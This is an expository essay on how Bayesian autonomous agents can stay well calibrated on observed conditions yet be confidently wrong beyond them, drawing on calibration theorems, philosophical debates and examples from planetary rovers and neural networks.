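# Bayesian Miscalibration in Long-Lived Autonomous Agents

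## How beliefs can fit the evidence and still be wrong

A Bayesian agent is a machine or program that assigns a probability to each of several descriptions of its surroundings, updates those probabilities by a fixed rule as observations come in, and chooses actions based on what it then expects to happen. It is miscalibrated when the probabilities it states don't match how often the events occur. An agent can be accurate about everything it has met so far and still be confidently wrong about something it has not met. Its past forecasts are excellent, but they come from a narrower range of situations than the one it is about to enter.

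This matters a good deal for a machine that must run for decades somewhere nobody knows well, but hardly at all for one that works for a week in a familiar place.

### Probabilities over hypotheses

A designer starts by listing the descriptions of the environment that the agent will take seriously. This list is the *hypothesis class*, H: every description to which the agent gives any probability at all. Each hypothesis h has a *prior* probability P(h), its probability before the evidence. The *likelihood* P(D | h) is the probability of the collected data D if h is true. Bayes' rule multiplies the two and rescales the results so that they sum to one, which yields the *posterior*, the probability after the evidence:

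P(h | D) = P(h) P(D | h) / Σ P(h′) P(D | h′), with the sum over every h′ in H.

To forecast the next observation x, the agent averages over its hypotheses by posterior weight. The result is the *predictive distribution*. If observations are independent once h is fixed, it is

P(x | D) = Σ P(h | D) P(x | h).

Several explanations usually fit the same data, and a system that keeps only one of them can be both wrong and overconfident. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) recommends averaging over these explanations on safety grounds.

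With two hypotheses, A and B, updating is easier to follow in *log-odds*, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities:

log [P(A | D) / P(B | D)] = log [P(A) / P(B)] + Σ log [P(xᵢ | A) / P(xᵢ | B)].

Each observation xᵢ adds one term. The term is positive if the observation was likelier under A, negative if it was likelier under B, and zero if it was equally likely under both. The average size of the step has a name too. If p is the true distribution and q a rival, the *KL divergence* is the average log-likelihood advantage of p per observation,

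KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)],

and Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, use exactly this quantity as the expected gain in log-odds for the true theory at each step. It is zero only when p and q are the same distribution.

Bayesian updating can converge on the truth only if the agent's set of hypotheses, H, includes it. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, gives the standard definition of *misspecification*, which is that the data come from a distribution g, and g(x) differs from P(x | h) for every h in H. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* illustrates this with a coin. An agent assumes that flips are independent, with a fixed unknown bias, and that all biases are equally likely. After k heads in n flips, it forecasts heads with probability (k + 1)/(n + 2). If the coin really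 has a fixed bias, the forecast converges to it. Suppose instead that the coin lands heads on every even flip and tails on every odd one. No fixed bias describes this coin, and the forecast settles near 50 percent, although anyone who spotted the pattern could predict every flip. Jewson warns that more data generally does not fix this kind of error.

The coin agent is, oddly, well calibrated. *Calibration* means that stated probabilities agree with frequencies, so that events given 30 percent happen 30 percent of the time:

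P(event | forecast = p) = p.

If an agent announces a 50 percent chance of heads before every coin flip and half the flips come up heads, its forecasts are calibrated, but they don't help predict any particular flip. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) makes the point more generally: a forecaster who always announces the overall rate is perfectly calibrated but doesn't show which cases are riskier. Philip Dawid proved in 1982 that a coherent Bayesian agent, whatever its prior, must be certain that it will be calibrated in the long run. *Failure of Calibration is Typical* (2013) finds that this confidence is typically misplaced.

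### Ten thousand crossings

A survey vehicle has made 10,000 crossings, all on slopes below 10 degrees. About 100 ended in a wheel failure. Its hypothesis class contains two hypotheses.

| | Prior | Failure rate below 10 degrees | Failure rate at 20 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis A | 0.99 | 1 percent | 1 percent |
| Hypothesis B | 0.01 | 1 percent | 50 percent |

Under A, slope makes no difference. Under B it makes none on gentle ground and a great deal on steep ground.

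Whatever the exact sequence of failures and successes was, it has some likelihood L, and L is the same number under both hypotheses, because they agree about every slope the vehicle has tried. So the posterior for A is

0.99 L / (0.99 L + 0.01 L) = 0.99,

which is the prior. In log-odds, the vehicle started at log 99, about 4.6 in natural logarithms, and then added zero ten thousand times.

The vehicle now reaches a slope of 20 degrees. Its predictive probability of a failure is

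0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.50 = 0.0149,

or about 1.5 percent. If B is true, the rate is 50 percent, and the vehicle has understated the danger more than thirtyfold. Below 10 degrees it forecasts 1 percent and sees 1 percent. The *observed conditions*, meaning the range of situations from which its evidence has come, stop at 10 degrees, and so does any support for its accuracy. An agent in this position is *locally calibrated, globally miscalibrated*: right about frequencies inside the observed conditions and systematically wrong or overconfident outside them.

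The vehicle averaged over its hypotheses, but including B raised its forecast only from 1 percent to 1.5 percent, because B had just 1 percent of the weight. Bengio and colleagues compare this kind of averaging to a vote by a committee of wise people whose theories fit the data equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which, and that member can be outvoted on whether an action does harm.

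Bengio and colleagues restate a version of the theorem that posteriors converge on the truth. It holds if observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, the true theory has a prior above zero, and all the theories are different distributions over the observations. The vehicle fails the last condition because A and B are the same distribution on slopes below 10 degrees, so the theorem does not guarantee that its posterior will converge on the truth. The same paper constructs a pair of theories that disagree about the first observation and agree about all later ones. An agent choosing between them permanently keeps whatever posterior it has after the first observation.

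If B is true, a crossing at 20 degrees moves the log-odds towards B by an average of 0.5 log(0.50/0.01) + 0.5 log(0.50/0.99), or about 1.6. Three such crossings would, on average, eliminate the vehicle's initial preference for A, which the 10,000 crossings could not do. The vehicle would lose one or two wheels in the process.

The setting is realistic. *Risk-aware Path Planning via Probabilistic Fusion of Traversability Prediction for Planetary Rovers* (2023) describes rovers that learn how much their wheels slip at each slope angle from measurements on their own past drives, and those measurements exist only for slopes the rover has driven. Engineers, rather than a machine, made a roughly similar mistake about wheels on Mars. The earlier rovers, Sojourner, Spirit and Opportunity, never suffered wheel damage, but Curiosity had significant damage after less than 4 km. *Assessing Mars Curiosity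 Rover Wheel Damage* (Rankin, Patel and colleagues, 2022) reports that investigators blamed pointed, embedded rocks of a kind nobody had seen at earlier landing sites, together with a control algorithm that drove every wheel at the same speed regardless of the terrain under it. The earlier record was accurate, but, as usually happens in real cases, more than one condition had changed. The terrain was different, and Curiosity is nearly five times as heavy as Spirit or Opportunity and has much thinner wheel skin.

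### Four sources of error

An agent can arrive at a confident false belief about unseen conditions in four ways, and they often occur together.

1. The evidence does not separate the hypotheses, so the prior settles the matter.
2. The hypothesis class omits the truth, so no amount of updating can reach it.
3. The world changes, so that beliefs which were once correct go out of date.
4. The agent's own actions determine which evidence arrives, so a mistaken belief can steer it away from the observations that would correct it.

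Decades of service make each of these more likely to matter, for different reasons.

A longer record in the same conditions does not help distinguish A from B, so even ten million gentle crossings would leave the log-odds at 4.6. The chance of having to leave those conditions, however, grows with time. Suppose the vehicle has a 3 percent chance each year of meeting a steep slope that it cannot avoid. An operator might accept that for one year, but over thirty years the chance is 1 − 0.97³⁰, or about 60 percent. Success also makes leaving those conditions more likely, because people keep using a machine that works. JPL, the NASA laboratory that built the Mars helicopter Ingenuity, planned up to five flights in 30 days, but Ingenuity flew 72 times over almost three years. Its navigation system tracked visual features on flat, pebbly ground, which was ample for the first five flights. According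 to JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024), the last flight took place among steep sand ripples with so little texture that the system most likely had too little to track. The helicopter landed hard and broke its rotor blades.

Designers write an agent's hypothesis class at the start, with what they know then, and a long mission leaves many opportunities for something to happen that they left out. After the two Voyager probes had flown for 47 years, NASA hoped to keep at least one instrument running on them into the 2030s, but added that unforeseen challenges could shorten that. Designers cannot write down a likelihood for a challenge they have not foreseen. A much wider class helps, but it may also contain more hypotheses that the evidence cannot separate, which makes the agent's beliefs depend more on its prior. *Can Bayesian Neural Networks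 Make Confident Predictions?* (2025) notes that an overly restrictive class can be confidently wrong, while many members of a very flexible one may fit the training data perfectly.

A belief that fit past evidence can become wrong when the world changes. *Artificial Intelligence for Long-Term Robot Autonomy* (2018), a survey of robots that run for weeks, months or years, separates short-term changes, such as furniture that moves between two visits to a room, from long-term ones. Over decades, slow changes add up, and the machine itself changes too. Voyager 1's plutonium generators produce less electricity each year, and a wheel is more worn after 10,000 crossings than it was on the first.

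Suppose the vehicle instead believes that 20-degree slopes are deadly when they are safe. It drives around them for years, gathering more and more data on gentle ground and none on steep ground. Such a belief is *self-confirming* because it leads to actions whose results never contradict it. The convergence theorems allow this. Leike (2016) points out in *Exploration Potential* that a Bayesian agent with the true environment in its model class learns to predict the value of the policy it follows, but its model of the environment need not converge to the truth. Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2020) analyse how this problem interacts with a model class that omits the true environment.

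### Ignorance is not an error

A second vehicle is identical to the first except that its priors for A and B are 0.5 each. After the same 10,000 crossings, its posterior also equals its prior. At 20 degrees it forecasts a failure with probability 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.50, which is 25.5 percent. That forecast is wrong whichever hypothesis is true, but the vehicle has made no mistake, because it has no evidence about steep slopes. An agent should have a wide posterior about unseen conditions when nothing has narrowed it.

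The first vehicle's 0.99 did not come from the crossings either. If engineers had tested a hundred comparable wheel designs on steep ground and found that one behaved as under B, 0.99 is a fair summary of what they learned, and a vehicle that turns out to have the bad wheels has been unlucky. If a programmer chose 0.99 because a constant failure rate looked like the natural assumption, no evidence supports that confidence. Bayes' rule treats the two cases identically, so someone has to ask where the prior came from to tell them apart.

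A single forecast also doesn't reveal which sort of uncertainty an agent has. A third vehicle that is sure the failure rate at 20 degrees is 25.5 percent would make the same forecast as the second for one crossing. But for ten crossings in a row without a failure, the third vehicle gives a probability of 0.745¹⁰, or about 5 percent, while the second gives about 45 percent, nearly all of it from the possibility that A is true and the slope was never dangerous. The second vehicle would also learn a lot from its first attempt, while the third would learn nothing. The two vehicles have different posteriors over hypotheses, but the forecast for the next event is an average over those hypotheses, so it can be the same for both.

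Spreading probability out in this way is possible in practice, at least in simple cases. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) tested two-class image classifiers on inputs further and further from the training data. A standard network remained overconfident far from the data, and so did one recalibrated with temperature scaling, a common method. With a simple Bayesian method, confidence fell towards one half, which is equivalent to guessing between two classes, but remained higher on familiar inputs. That higher confidence is also necessary, because a vehicle that answered 50 percent to everything would never be overconfident but would be unusable.

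### Who has to decide

Different priors can quickly lead to different decisions. Suppose that crossing the steep slope gains the mission 5 units of value and a wheel failure loses it 100. The first vehicle expects to lose 1.5 units to failures, so it crosses. The second expects to lose 25.5, so it goes around. If B is true, crossing loses 50 units to failures on average. The two vehicles have identical failure records, so a person who judges them by those records alone cannot tell which one will cross the slope.

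The designer of such an agent has to choose which hypotheses to include, how much prior weight to give each one, and what the sensors must measure for the evidence to separate them. The operator decides how far to let the agent go beyond the observed conditions, and whether three deliberate crossings at 20 degrees are worth the risk to the wheels. Whoever approves the agent has to set its operating limits and specify what evidence would justify widening them. People who run software agents face similar decisions, often from a worse starting point, because their agents can be overconfident even about the task at hand. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) asked AI coding agents to estimate the chance of success on 100 programming tasks. For attempts that failed, 62 percent of the estimates put that chance at 70 percent or more. This fault is easier to catch than the vehicle's,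 because comparing the estimates with the outcomes reveals it.

Distance and age prevent the usual remedy, human intervention. Voyager 1 stopped returning usable data in November 2026. At that distance, a command and its reply take about 48 hours, according to IBTimes UK's *NASA's Voyager 1 Hits Historic One Light-Day Milestone*. An autonomous vehicle at the foot of a slope that far away would have to act on the probabilities it already had.

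## What a good forecasting record proves

Someone deciding whether to approve an autonomous agent will usually start with its forecasting record, a dated list of the probabilities it gave and what then happened. Suppose a remote relay station forecasts each evening how likely its radio link is to drop out the next day. After 10,000 days, or about 27 years, nearly all its forecasts have been close to 1 percent, and the link has dropped out on 100 days.

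The usual calibration check groups forecasts by stated probability and plots each group's observed frequency against that probability. If the forecaster is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal, apart from chance variation. With n independent forecasts of probability p, the observed frequency varies by chance with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). For the relay station that is 0.1 percentage points, so the record rules out a long-run dropout rate of 2 percent, and even 1.3 percent would be surprising. The other possibilities it rules out depend on which days the reviewer examines.

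### Dawid's theorem

In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, Dawid (1982) considered a *coherent* forecaster, meaning one whose probabilities obey the laws of probability. No combination of bets that such a forecaster regards as fair is certain to lose. Each day the forecaster sees what happened, updates its probabilities, and announces a probability for the next day's event.

A reviewer then picks a test set of days. Any rule will do, even one that depends on past outcomes or on the forecast itself, as long as the reviewer decides whether a day counts before seeing that day's outcome. (A reviewer who could look ahead might pick only the days without a dropout, and find a frequency of zero.) Let Yᵢ be 1 if the event happens on day i and 0 if it doesn't, let qᵢ be the forecast for that day, and let sᵢ be 1 if the day is in the test set and 0 otherwise. With N = Σ sᵢ days selected so far,

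observed frequency = Σ sᵢYᵢ / N, and average forecast = Σ sᵢqᵢ / N.

Dawid proved that the forecaster gives probability one to these two numbers converging, if the test set grows without limit.

Since qᵢ is the forecaster's own expectation of Yᵢ given everything known the day before, the forecaster expects the discrepancy Yᵢ − qᵢ to be zero on average. A running total of these discrepancies is therefore a *martingale*, which means its expected value tomorrow is its value today. Dawid adds up the discrepancies on the selected days after dividing each by the number of days selected so far, so the first counts in full, the second is halved, and the third is divided by three. This total is also a martingale, and its variance can never exceed ¼(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …), or about 0.41. A martingale with bounded variance converges to a finite limit with probability one. By a standard lemma, the plain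 average of the discrepancies must then converge to zero.

That argument uses only the forecaster's own expectations and nothing about the environment, so the theorem covers foolish forecasters as well as good ones. In a comment printed with Dawid's paper, Joseph Kadane mentions a person who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. That person is coherent and therefore certain of being calibrated.

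The martingale argument does give the reviewer a usable test. If the forecasts are right, the discrepancies are uncorrelated even where the events themselves depend on one another, so

z = Σ sᵢ(Yᵢ − qᵢ) / √(Σ sᵢqᵢ(1 − qᵢ))

should behave roughly like a standard normal variable on any large test set with a fair number of expected events. Values beyond 3 in either direction are hard to reconcile with the forecasts.

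### A forecaster that cannot doubt itself

Suppose an agent announces its median forecast for the next day's maximum temperature every day, so it thinks the maximum is equally likely to be above or below that figure. Over 1,000 days, the maximum is above the forecast 800 times. An observer would conclude that the agent guesses low. But the agent gave each of those events a probability of one half, given everything before it, so it must treat them like 1,000 tosses of a fair coin and the 800 as an extremely unlikely coincidence. It also gives the next day's maximum a one-half probability of exceeding its forecast. The agent may raise its forecasts as it sees warmer weather, but it can't believe that a forecast it has announced is probably below the true median.

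Dawid points out that an agent making forecasts one after another cannot coherently recalibrate them using its own record. If it has rained on 20 percent of the days to which the agent gave a 30 percent chance of rain, recalibrating would mean announcing 20 percent the next time it arrives at 30 percent. But the agent already knew its record when it arrived at 30 percent, so it would be giving two probabilities to one event on the same evidence.

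Dawid was unhappy with his own result because it has coherent forecasters give probability zero to their own long-run miscalibration. Miscalibration is common, and Cromwell's rule forbids giving probability zero to anything that might happen. He concluded that forecasters should treat their probabilities as provisional and replace them after a bad enough record, even though doing so breaks coherence and may not improve their forecasts. Kadane objected that no finite run of results constrains a long-run limit, and that a complete set of probabilities already specifies how to respond to every possible record, so a bad record is no reason to replace them.

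Kadane's objection is fair for an ideal agent, but he also thinks that nobody could write down such a complete set of probabilities. A machine has only the hypotheses its designers thought of. Dawid considers the dilemma harmless for statistical systems like this, because their users will modify or discard them once they stop working. Nobody is there to do that on a distant machine, so the designer has to build in a check outside the posterior.

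### What happens on the day after a dropout

Suppose the relay station forecasts dropouts the way the coin agent forecasts heads, treating days as independent. Dawid uses the same forecaster to show how weak the ordinary calibration check can be. Its forecasts end up calibrated whenever the overall frequency settles down, so passing the check is almost no evidence that the days are independent.

Dawid's alternative is to test only the days that follow a 1, here the days after a dropout. Suppose dropouts cluster, so that the chance of one is 20 percent after a dropout and about 0.8 percent after a normal day, which still gives 1 percent overall. Of the 10,000 days, 100 follow a dropout. The forecasts imply one dropout on those 100 days, but about 20 occur, so z is about 19. On the other 9,900 days, about 80 dropouts occur against an expected 99, which gives a z of −1.9 that few reviewers would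 investigate.

The reviewer could have found this in about three years instead of 27. Eleven dropouts would have occurred by then, and if the 1 percent figure were right, the chance that two or more of them were followed by another dropout the next day would be only about 0.5 percent. Recalibrating the station from its overall record would not have helped, because its points were already on the diagonal. An operator who planned to resend an urgent command the day after a dropout would have badly overestimated the chance of getting through.

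### When forecasts really do come right

Some theorems hold under the true probabilities, not just the forecaster's own, but they require an assumption about the truth. In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved one about the *merging of opinions*. Let P be the true distribution over whole sequences of observations and Q the agent's. P is *absolutely continuous* with respect to Q if every event with positive probability under P also has positive probability under Q. If so, with P-probability one, the largest difference between the probabilities P and Q assign to any future event, given the observations so far, shrinks to zero as observations accumulate.

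The simplest way to satisfy the condition is a *grain of truth*, which means that Q is a mixture λP + (1 − λ)R with λ above zero. Then Q(D) is at least λP(D) for every finite record D, and so

log [P(D) / Q(D)] ≤ log (1/λ).

The left side is the total log-likelihood advantage of the truth over the agent's forecasts, and it is bounded however long the mission lasts. If λ is 0.001, the bound is 6.9. For a yes-or-no event, a forecast that is off by 10 percentage points adds at least 0.02 to the total on average, so the agent should expect at most about 345 days with errors that large. The bound does not determine when those days come. If a hypothesis matches the truth for twenty years and then departs from it, the agent has no reason to discount it in the meantime, and may make its errors in year twenty-one.

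Absolute continuity is also a strong condition. The relay station does not meet it even if its dropouts are independent with a rate of exactly 1 percent. Under the true distribution, the long-run frequency is then exactly 1 percent with probability one, but a prior spread evenly over all rates gives that value probability zero. The daily forecasts still converge. This is *weak merging*, or agreement about events within a fixed horizon. *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures* (2025) shows that, for computable distributions that start out close enough, the individual sequences on which weak merging is guaranteed are those that satisfy a suitable list of computable statistical laws.

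Both kinds of merging concern only the sequence the agent goes on to observe. If the relay station never uses its spare antenna, P and Q can merge completely and still disagree about how often that antenna would fail. The same was true of the survey vehicle's two hypotheses about steep slopes.

Joseph Doob's theorem of 1953 is a parallel result about the posterior over hypotheses. *Deceptive Credences* (Gong, Kadane and colleagues, 2021) restates it as follows: for any hypothesis whose truth the whole infinite sequence of data would settle, the agent gives probability one to its posterior going to 1 if the hypothesis is true and to 0 if it is false. *Bayesian Orgulity* (Belot, 2013) gives an example that the theorem does not cover: one can learn a coin's bias from its tosses, but not whether it is a nickel, a dime or a quarter.

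Doob's guarantee, too, holds only under the agent's own prior. In the 1960s, David Freedman asked what happens when a given hypothesis is true. For independent trials with finitely many possible outcomes, he found that the posterior converges on the truth whenever the prior gives some probability to every neighbourhood of it. With infinitely many possible outcomes, that condition is not enough. For any two hypotheses, there is a prior that gives some probability to every neighbourhood of the true one and still leads the agent to become certain of the other. Some priors do lead the agent to the truth whichever hypothesis is true, but the designer has to choose one deliberately.

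### Sequences that defeat every forecaster

Dawid thought it doubtful, though not impossible, that some coherent forecaster might be calibrated whatever happened. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, settled the question in a single page. Let an adversary who knows the forecast x make the event happen with probability x + ½ if x is at most ½, and with probability 1 − x if it is larger. Events given 30 percent then happen 80 percent of the time, and events given 90 percent happen 10 percent of the time. No forecast comes true as often as stated. (The jump at one half is essential, since any continuous rule would leave at least one forecast that did.)

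A cruder adversary makes it snow exactly when the forecast probability of snow is below one half. The forecaster then fails even *high-low calibration*, which requires only that the average difference between forecast and outcome approach zero separately for forecasts below one half and for the rest. Mark Schervish showed in 1985 that every forecaster fails this test on uncountably many sequences, and that uncountably many sequences make all computable forecasters fail it. Dawid replied that sequences of the second kind must still be rare in some sense, because every computable Bayesian forecaster assigns the whole set of them probability zero.

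*Failure of Calibration is Typical* uses a different measure of rarity, from topology. Two players take turns extending a sequence of snowy and snowless days, each adding as many days as they like. A set of sequences is *meagre*, or topologically negligible, if the second player can always force the infinite result to fall outside it. To keep a given forecaster from being high-low calibrated, the second player adds snowy days when the forecast is low and snowless days when it is high, until the average discrepancy on either the high-forecast or the low-forecast days is at least 0.25 in size. The second player does this on every turn, so the average for at least one of the two groups never settles at zero. The set of sequences on which the forecaster is calibrated is therefore meagre, and failure is typical in this topological sense.

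Suppose the average of 10,000 low forecasts has so far exactly matched the frequency of snow. Each further low forecast followed by snow adds more than 0.5 to the total discrepancy, so another 10,000 are enough to bring the average discrepancy to 0.25. "Typical" here means that any finite record, however good, can be followed by an equally long run of failures. No record could rule this out, but that doesn't establish how probable such a run is.

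The adversary wins only if it knows the exact forecast and exploits a sharp boundary. Foster and Vohra showed in 1998 that a forecaster who randomises can be calibrated against every opponent, and *Adaptive Conformal Inference through the Lens of Blackwell Approachability* (2025) uses such a forecaster as a component in a larger method. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) proves that an idealised predictor achieves a smoothed version of calibration on every sequence, where days count by weights that fade out gradually. These results somewhat limit what a reviewer can infer from calibration, because a randomising forecaster can achieve it while knowing nothing about how its environment works.

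### The dispute over Bayesian overconfidence

Belot raises a broader objection in *Bayesian Orgulity* ("orgulity" means pride). Bayesian agents must be certain that they will reach the truth, which rules out what he considers reasonable modesty. Suppose an agent watches an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s and judges whether the whole sequence is periodic. No finite stretch can settle this. If the agent stays open to persuasion in both directions, it will keep changing its mind forever on topologically typical sequences, yet it must be certain that it will reach the truth. Other methods do no better on this problem.

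One reply questions whether topology is a good guide to what is normal. Nielsen and Stewart (2019), in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, note that the frequency of heads for a fair coin tends to one half with probability one, yet the set of sequences with this property is meagre. Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues (2018), in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, argue that Belot's standard would itself require extreme opinions about long-run frequencies. On a topologically typical sequence, the running frequency comes close to both 0 and 1 infinitely often. The designer of a relay station seems to have little reason to treat that as the ordinary case. Cisewski and colleagues prefer to judge modesty by whether rival opinions respond to shared new evidence.

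Nielsen and Stewart still think Belot has a point, because his argument needs only the premise that modesty is sometimes permissible. They respond as Adam Elga proposed in 2016, by giving up *countable additivity*, the rule that the probability of an infinite list of mutually exclusive events is the sum of their probabilities. The statistician Bruno de Finetti had already objected that this rule forbids a fair lottery over all the whole numbers, because the equal chances would add up to infinity if positive and to zero if not. Elga described a *finitely additive* agent, one that obeys the rule only for finite lists, which is certain that its opinion on one particular hypothesis will fail to converge on the truth. Nielsen and Stewart then proved that an agent can have any probabilities for events that finitely many observations can settle and still have this kind of modesty about every topologically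 large set of failures.

That proof also limits how much the remedy can matter in practice, because a modest agent and an immodest one can agree about every finite stretch of the future and so announce the same forecast every day. Gong and colleagues add that some of these modest agents can assign positive probability to becoming certain of a falsehood, and that they could not tell this from becoming certain of a truth. They act on the certainty either way, so the modesty in their prior has no effect on their decisions.

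Simon Huttegger argued in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds* that most of the worry goes away with a large but finite number of observations. In *Rethinking Convergence to the Truth* (2022), he keeps the ordinary axioms but adds infinitely large and infinitely small numbers, which leaves the agent a real chance of failure on questions that finite evidence cannot approach. The mathematics is still unsettled. A 2021 theorem by Nielsen gave two conditions as necessary and sufficient for *almost-uniform* convergence. Under this kind of convergence, the posterior reaches each level of accuracy by some fixed date, outside a single set of exceptions with small probability. Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe (2026), in *Almost-Uniform Bayesian Convergence to the Truth Is Not Characterized by Countable Additivity*, constructed a counterexample that meets both conditions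 and converges with probability one, but not almost uniformly. A mission with an end date needs such a deadline, which convergence with probability one does not provide.

### Reading the record

A clean record supports only the conclusion that events happened about as often as the agent forecast, on the kinds of day that the reviewer tested in sufficient numbers. The agent's certainty that it is calibrated adds no evidence. A failed test is more informative because it counts against the whole model. The reviewer should therefore look for failures, using rules that select days where particular faults would show.

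| Test set | Fault it can expose |
|---|---|
| Days after an event, or after two in a row | Events cluster, but the agent treats them as independent |
| Forecasts below 50 percent, and the rest, separately | Errors in opposite directions cancel in the total |
| One season, terrain or operating mode at a time | The overall rate is right, but the rate in each condition is wrong |
| The most recent year | The machine or its surroundings have changed |
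| Days with the most extreme sensor readings so far | Forecasts get worse towards the edge of the observed conditions |
| Days on which the agent took precautions | The model leaves out the effect of the agent's own actions |

All of these satisfy Dawid's restriction, because the reviewer can apply them before seeing the day's outcome. The reviewer should also choose the list of tests before reading the record, since someone who invents tests afterwards can always find a failure. Even with a fixed list, running 50 independent tests, each with a 1 percent chance of a false alarm, gives about a 40 percent chance of at least one. Dividing the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.02 percent for each, keeps the overall chance at about 1 percent. It also makes each test less sensitive, so a short list of likely faults is better than a long one.

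Each result should be reported with the number of days it covers. Thirty days without a dropout seem to support forecasts of 1 percent, but a true rate of 5 percent would also produce thirty such days about one time in five. The formal definition of calibration counts a forecaster as calibrated on any rule that selects only finitely many days, so the survey vehicle passes the test for 20-degree slopes even though that test set is empty.

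## Finding what the evidence leaves undecided

Some gaps in the evidence are easy to find. For example, a quick check of the survey vehicle's records shows that it has never crossed a 20-degree slope. Other gaps are harder to notice, because an agent may record every relevant quantity daily for years and still learn nothing about some combination of them. The designer needs to find these gaps before the agent leaves, while they are still easy to fill.

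### Green and grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the problem its general form in the 1950s. He called an object *grue* if someone observes it before some future date t and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald that anyone has examined so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore give the same probability to every observation before t, but predict different colors for the first new emerald observed after it.

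Suppose an agent starts with 60 percent on green, 0.1 percent on grue, and 39.9 percent on the hypothesis that each emerald is green with probability one half. Observing ten green emeralds almost eliminates the coin-toss hypothesis. Green rises to 99.8 percent and grue to 0.17 percent, so the ratio between them is still 600 to 1. As with the survey vehicle's two hypotheses, evidence cannot change the ratio between the probabilities of hypotheses that agree about everything observed.

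Goodman argued that we can't reject grue just because its definition mentions a date. Someone who grew up with the words "grue" and "bleen" (blue if observed before t, otherwise green) would have to mention a date to define "green". Which hypothesis is simpler depends on the language, and in a machine it depends on the variables the designer chose. Nobody seriously doubts that emeralds will stay green, but that confidence must come from something other than the list of emeralds. Engineering has less artificial cases. The hypotheses "the seal holds" and "the seal holds until its fifteenth winter" make the same predictions for fourteen years, and someone who knows the rubber might take the second seriously.

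### Two valves that always move together

A probe's software predicts the change in battery temperature, y, from the settings of two coolant valves, x₁ and x₂, measured from their normal positions. The model is

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + noise,

and each weight has an independent standard normal prior, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For ten years the controller has moved the valves together, so x₁ = x₂ in every record.

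It helps to replace the weights with their sum, s = w₁ + w₂, and their difference, d = w₁ − w₂. Then

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ = s(x₁ + x₂)/2 + d(x₁ − x₂)/2.

While the valves move together, the last term is zero, so the likelihood depends only on s. With enough data, the agent learns that s is 2. Under the prior, s and d are independent, and each has a variance of 1 + 1 = 2. Learning s therefore doesn't change the agent's belief about d, which keeps its prior mean of 0 and standard deviation of √2, about 1.41.

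Then a fault forces the controller to open one valve and close the other, so the input is (1, −1). The predicted change is d, or 0 ± 1.41 degrees. If the true weights are 5 and −3, which also add up to 2, the temperature rises by 8 degrees.

The agent did report some uncertainty, but its standard deviation of 1.41 came from the designer's prior and was far too small. The true difference of 8 degrees lies 5.7 standard deviations from the prior mean, and the agent gave a difference that large a probability of about 1 in 65 million. With a prior standard deviation of 5 for each weight, the agent would have predicted 0 ± 7.07, and a difference of 8 degrees would not have been surprising.

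Real valves never match perfectly, but small mismatches help very little. If the settings differ at random by about 0.01 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 degree, ten thousand records reduce the uncertainty about d only from 1.41 to 1.15. A single record at (1, −1) would provide four times as much information about d as all of them. Small mismatches also produce errors too small to notice in one noisy reading. At (1, 0.9), for example, the agent predicts 1.9 degrees and the truth is 2.3.

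### Inputs that a neural network has never seen vary

A neural network computes weighted sums of its inputs and passes them through a nonlinear function, often ReLU, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) showed that such networks can have the valve problem in a worse form. *Covariate shift* means that different inputs occur while the rule linking inputs to outcomes stays the same.

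Their basic lemma concerns an input that is zero in every training example. A first-layer weight attached to that input is always multiplied by zero, so it cannot affect the likelihood. If its prior is independent of the prior for all the other weights, its posterior is exactly its prior. They extend this result to any linear relation among the inputs that holds throughout the training data. If the weights have independent normal priors, the matching combination of weights also keeps its prior. For the valves, that relation is x₁ − x₂ = 0.

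Images of handwritten digits have corner pixels that are always black. If noise later brightens a corner, a Bayesian network multiplies that brightness by weights drawn from the prior. In the valve model, averaging over such weights gives a prediction of zero. With ReLU the average isn't zero, because ReLU replaces negative values with zero. For a normal weight w with mean zero and standard deviation α, and an input x, the average of max(0, wx) is about 0.4α|x|, so the noise changes what the next layer receives even after averaging.

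The usual alternative is a *point estimate*, the most probable setting of the weights, which is close to what ordinary training produces. With a prior centred on zero, the point estimate sets every unconstrained weight to zero and so leaves out the noisy corner.

Izmailov and others had already found a case of this kind. They sampled the posterior of ResNet-20, an image classifier, with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow method that comes close to the exact posterior. On ordinary photographs, the average over samples beat the point estimate by over 5 percentage points. On the most heavily pixelated photographs, its accuracy was 44 percent, compared with 69 percent for the point estimate.

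Izmailov and colleagues tested their explanation by adding noise to digit images along specific directions. Noise along the 50 directions in which the training images varied least badly hurt the Bayesian average but hardly affected the point estimate. The two did about equally well with noise along the 50 directions in which the images varied most. This is good evidence for the explanation, although they could only test fairly small networks because the sampling took so much computation.

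Bayesian approximations that need less compute often avoid the problem because they stay close to a point estimate. A *deep ensemble*, for instance, averages the predictions of several separately trained networks, and training has pushed the weights that the data don't constrain towards zero in each one. Setting a weight to zero assumes that its input doesn't matter. That assumption is reasonable for noise in the corner of an image but not for the valves, where a point estimate would predict a change of exactly 0 degrees and report no uncertainty.

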